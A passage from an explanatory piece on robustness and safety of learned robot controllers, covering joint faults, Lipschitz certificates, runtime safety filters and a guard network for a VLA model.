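| Friction setting of 300 (normal is 1) | 55.1% | 52.9% | 59.2% |
| One joint locked | 48.4% | 47.5% | 55.2% |

The averages combine very different results. Locking a joint near the shoulder reduced success to zero, while locking one near the wrist left it at 86.9%. Some tasks are physically impossible with a locked joint, but friction does not put any position out of reach. The drop from 96.6% to 55.1% with friction therefore shows that the model failed at tasks the arm could still do.

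Training for altered commands did not help, probably because a locked joint puts the arm in different states than random changes to the commands do. Even when Jo and colleagues released the joint partway through a run, the model was less likely to finish the task the longer the joint had been locked.

J-PARC adds a small network that infers the fault from recent joint movements and corrects the commanded hand movement. The network uses memory, as the hysteresis rule does, because a single observation does not show that a joint is failing to respond. J-PARC recovered only a small part of the lost performance.

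Lower sensitivity can reduce a robot's tolerance for weak motors. The one-number robot, whose tilt grows by 20% per cycle, stays up only if its effective gain exceeds 0.2. If a worn motor delivers a fraction m of each commanded correction, a controller with gain k has an effective gain of m·k. With k = 1.2, the robot stays up as long as the motor delivers more than a sixth of each correction. The smoother controller, with k = 0.3, handles random sensor noise better, but the robot falls once the motor delivers less than two-thirds of each correction.

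### What does a certificate prove?

A certificate is a mathematical proof that a property holds for every input in a stated range. For a controller, the property might be that no observation error of up to 0.05 changes a joint target by more than 0.25 rad. Proving this rules out inputs in that range where such an error would cause a larger change, which random tests and adversarial searches can both miss.

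Such a certificate does not prove that the original action was right, or cover errors above 0.05. It also applies to only one pass through the network. To prove that the running robot stays safe, an engineer has to combine the certificate with a model of the robot's dynamics, and the proof holds only to the extent that the model is accurate.

Tighter certificates are harder to compute. The product of the layers' norms gives an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant that is easy to calculate for a fully connected network of almost any size. But the true constant may be far lower, because the input direction that one layer stretches most is rarely mapped to the direction that the next layer stretches most.

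Exact answers are much harder to compute. Many networks use units that are either on or off, and such a network is linear as long as none of its units switches. A network with 300 of these units has up to 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, or about 10⁹⁰. Verification programs avoid checking most of them by proving that whole groups of patterns cannot occur or cannot violate the property being checked. In 2017, the program Reluplex proved properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 units each. Later programs handle much larger networks, but usually only for small changes to one chosen input.

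A walking controller with hidden layers of 512, 256 and 128 units has 896 hidden units, so a useful local certificate may be feasible. A tight certificate for all its possible observations is much harder. VLA models such as OpenVLA have billions of weights, and even a valid bound on their response to small pixel changes could be too loose to be useful.

### Checking commands while the robot runs

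A runtime safety filter checks each command before it reaches the motors and replaces any that could lead to an unsafe state. Unlike a fixed speed or force limit, it takes the current situation into account. Suppose an arm can brake at b m/s² and its sensors place a stationary person d metres away, with an error of at most e. Ignoring delay, the filter allows a speed towards the person of up to

v = √(2·b·(d − e))

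With b = 2, d = 0.3 and e = 0.05, the limit is 1 m/s. If the network commands 3 m/s, the filter reduces it to 1 m/s, whether the cause was a sensor error, a network that reacts too sharply to small input changes, or one that is consistently wrong. A certificate limits only how far a small error can move the network's command, so a certified network can still give a wrong command, and the filter then limits the consequences.

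The filter can fail if its own observations are wrong. Suppose the distance reading is 0.3 m when the person is only 0.1 m away, an error of 20 cm instead of at most 5 cm. The arm needs 0.25 m to stop from 1 m/s, so it hits the person at about 0.77 m/s even if it brakes immediately. If the sensors miss the person entirely, the filter does not slow the arm at all. A filter with sensors separate from the network's is less likely to make the same mistake as the network.

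A formula like this also covers only the hazards its designer included. It would not stop the arm from picking up a knife. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a guard network to recognise unsafe behaviour from the π0 model's internal signals and halt the robot. On tasks similar to those in its training data, the guard reduced the rate of unsafe behaviour from 90.9% to 31.4%. On two types of task absent from that data, the rate fell from 98.3% to 46.7%.

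The guard also stopped some harmless runs, which lowered success on normal tasks by about 4 percentage points when the tasks were familiar and 10 when they were new. It offers no proof of safety, and it missed between a third and a half of the unsafe behaviour.
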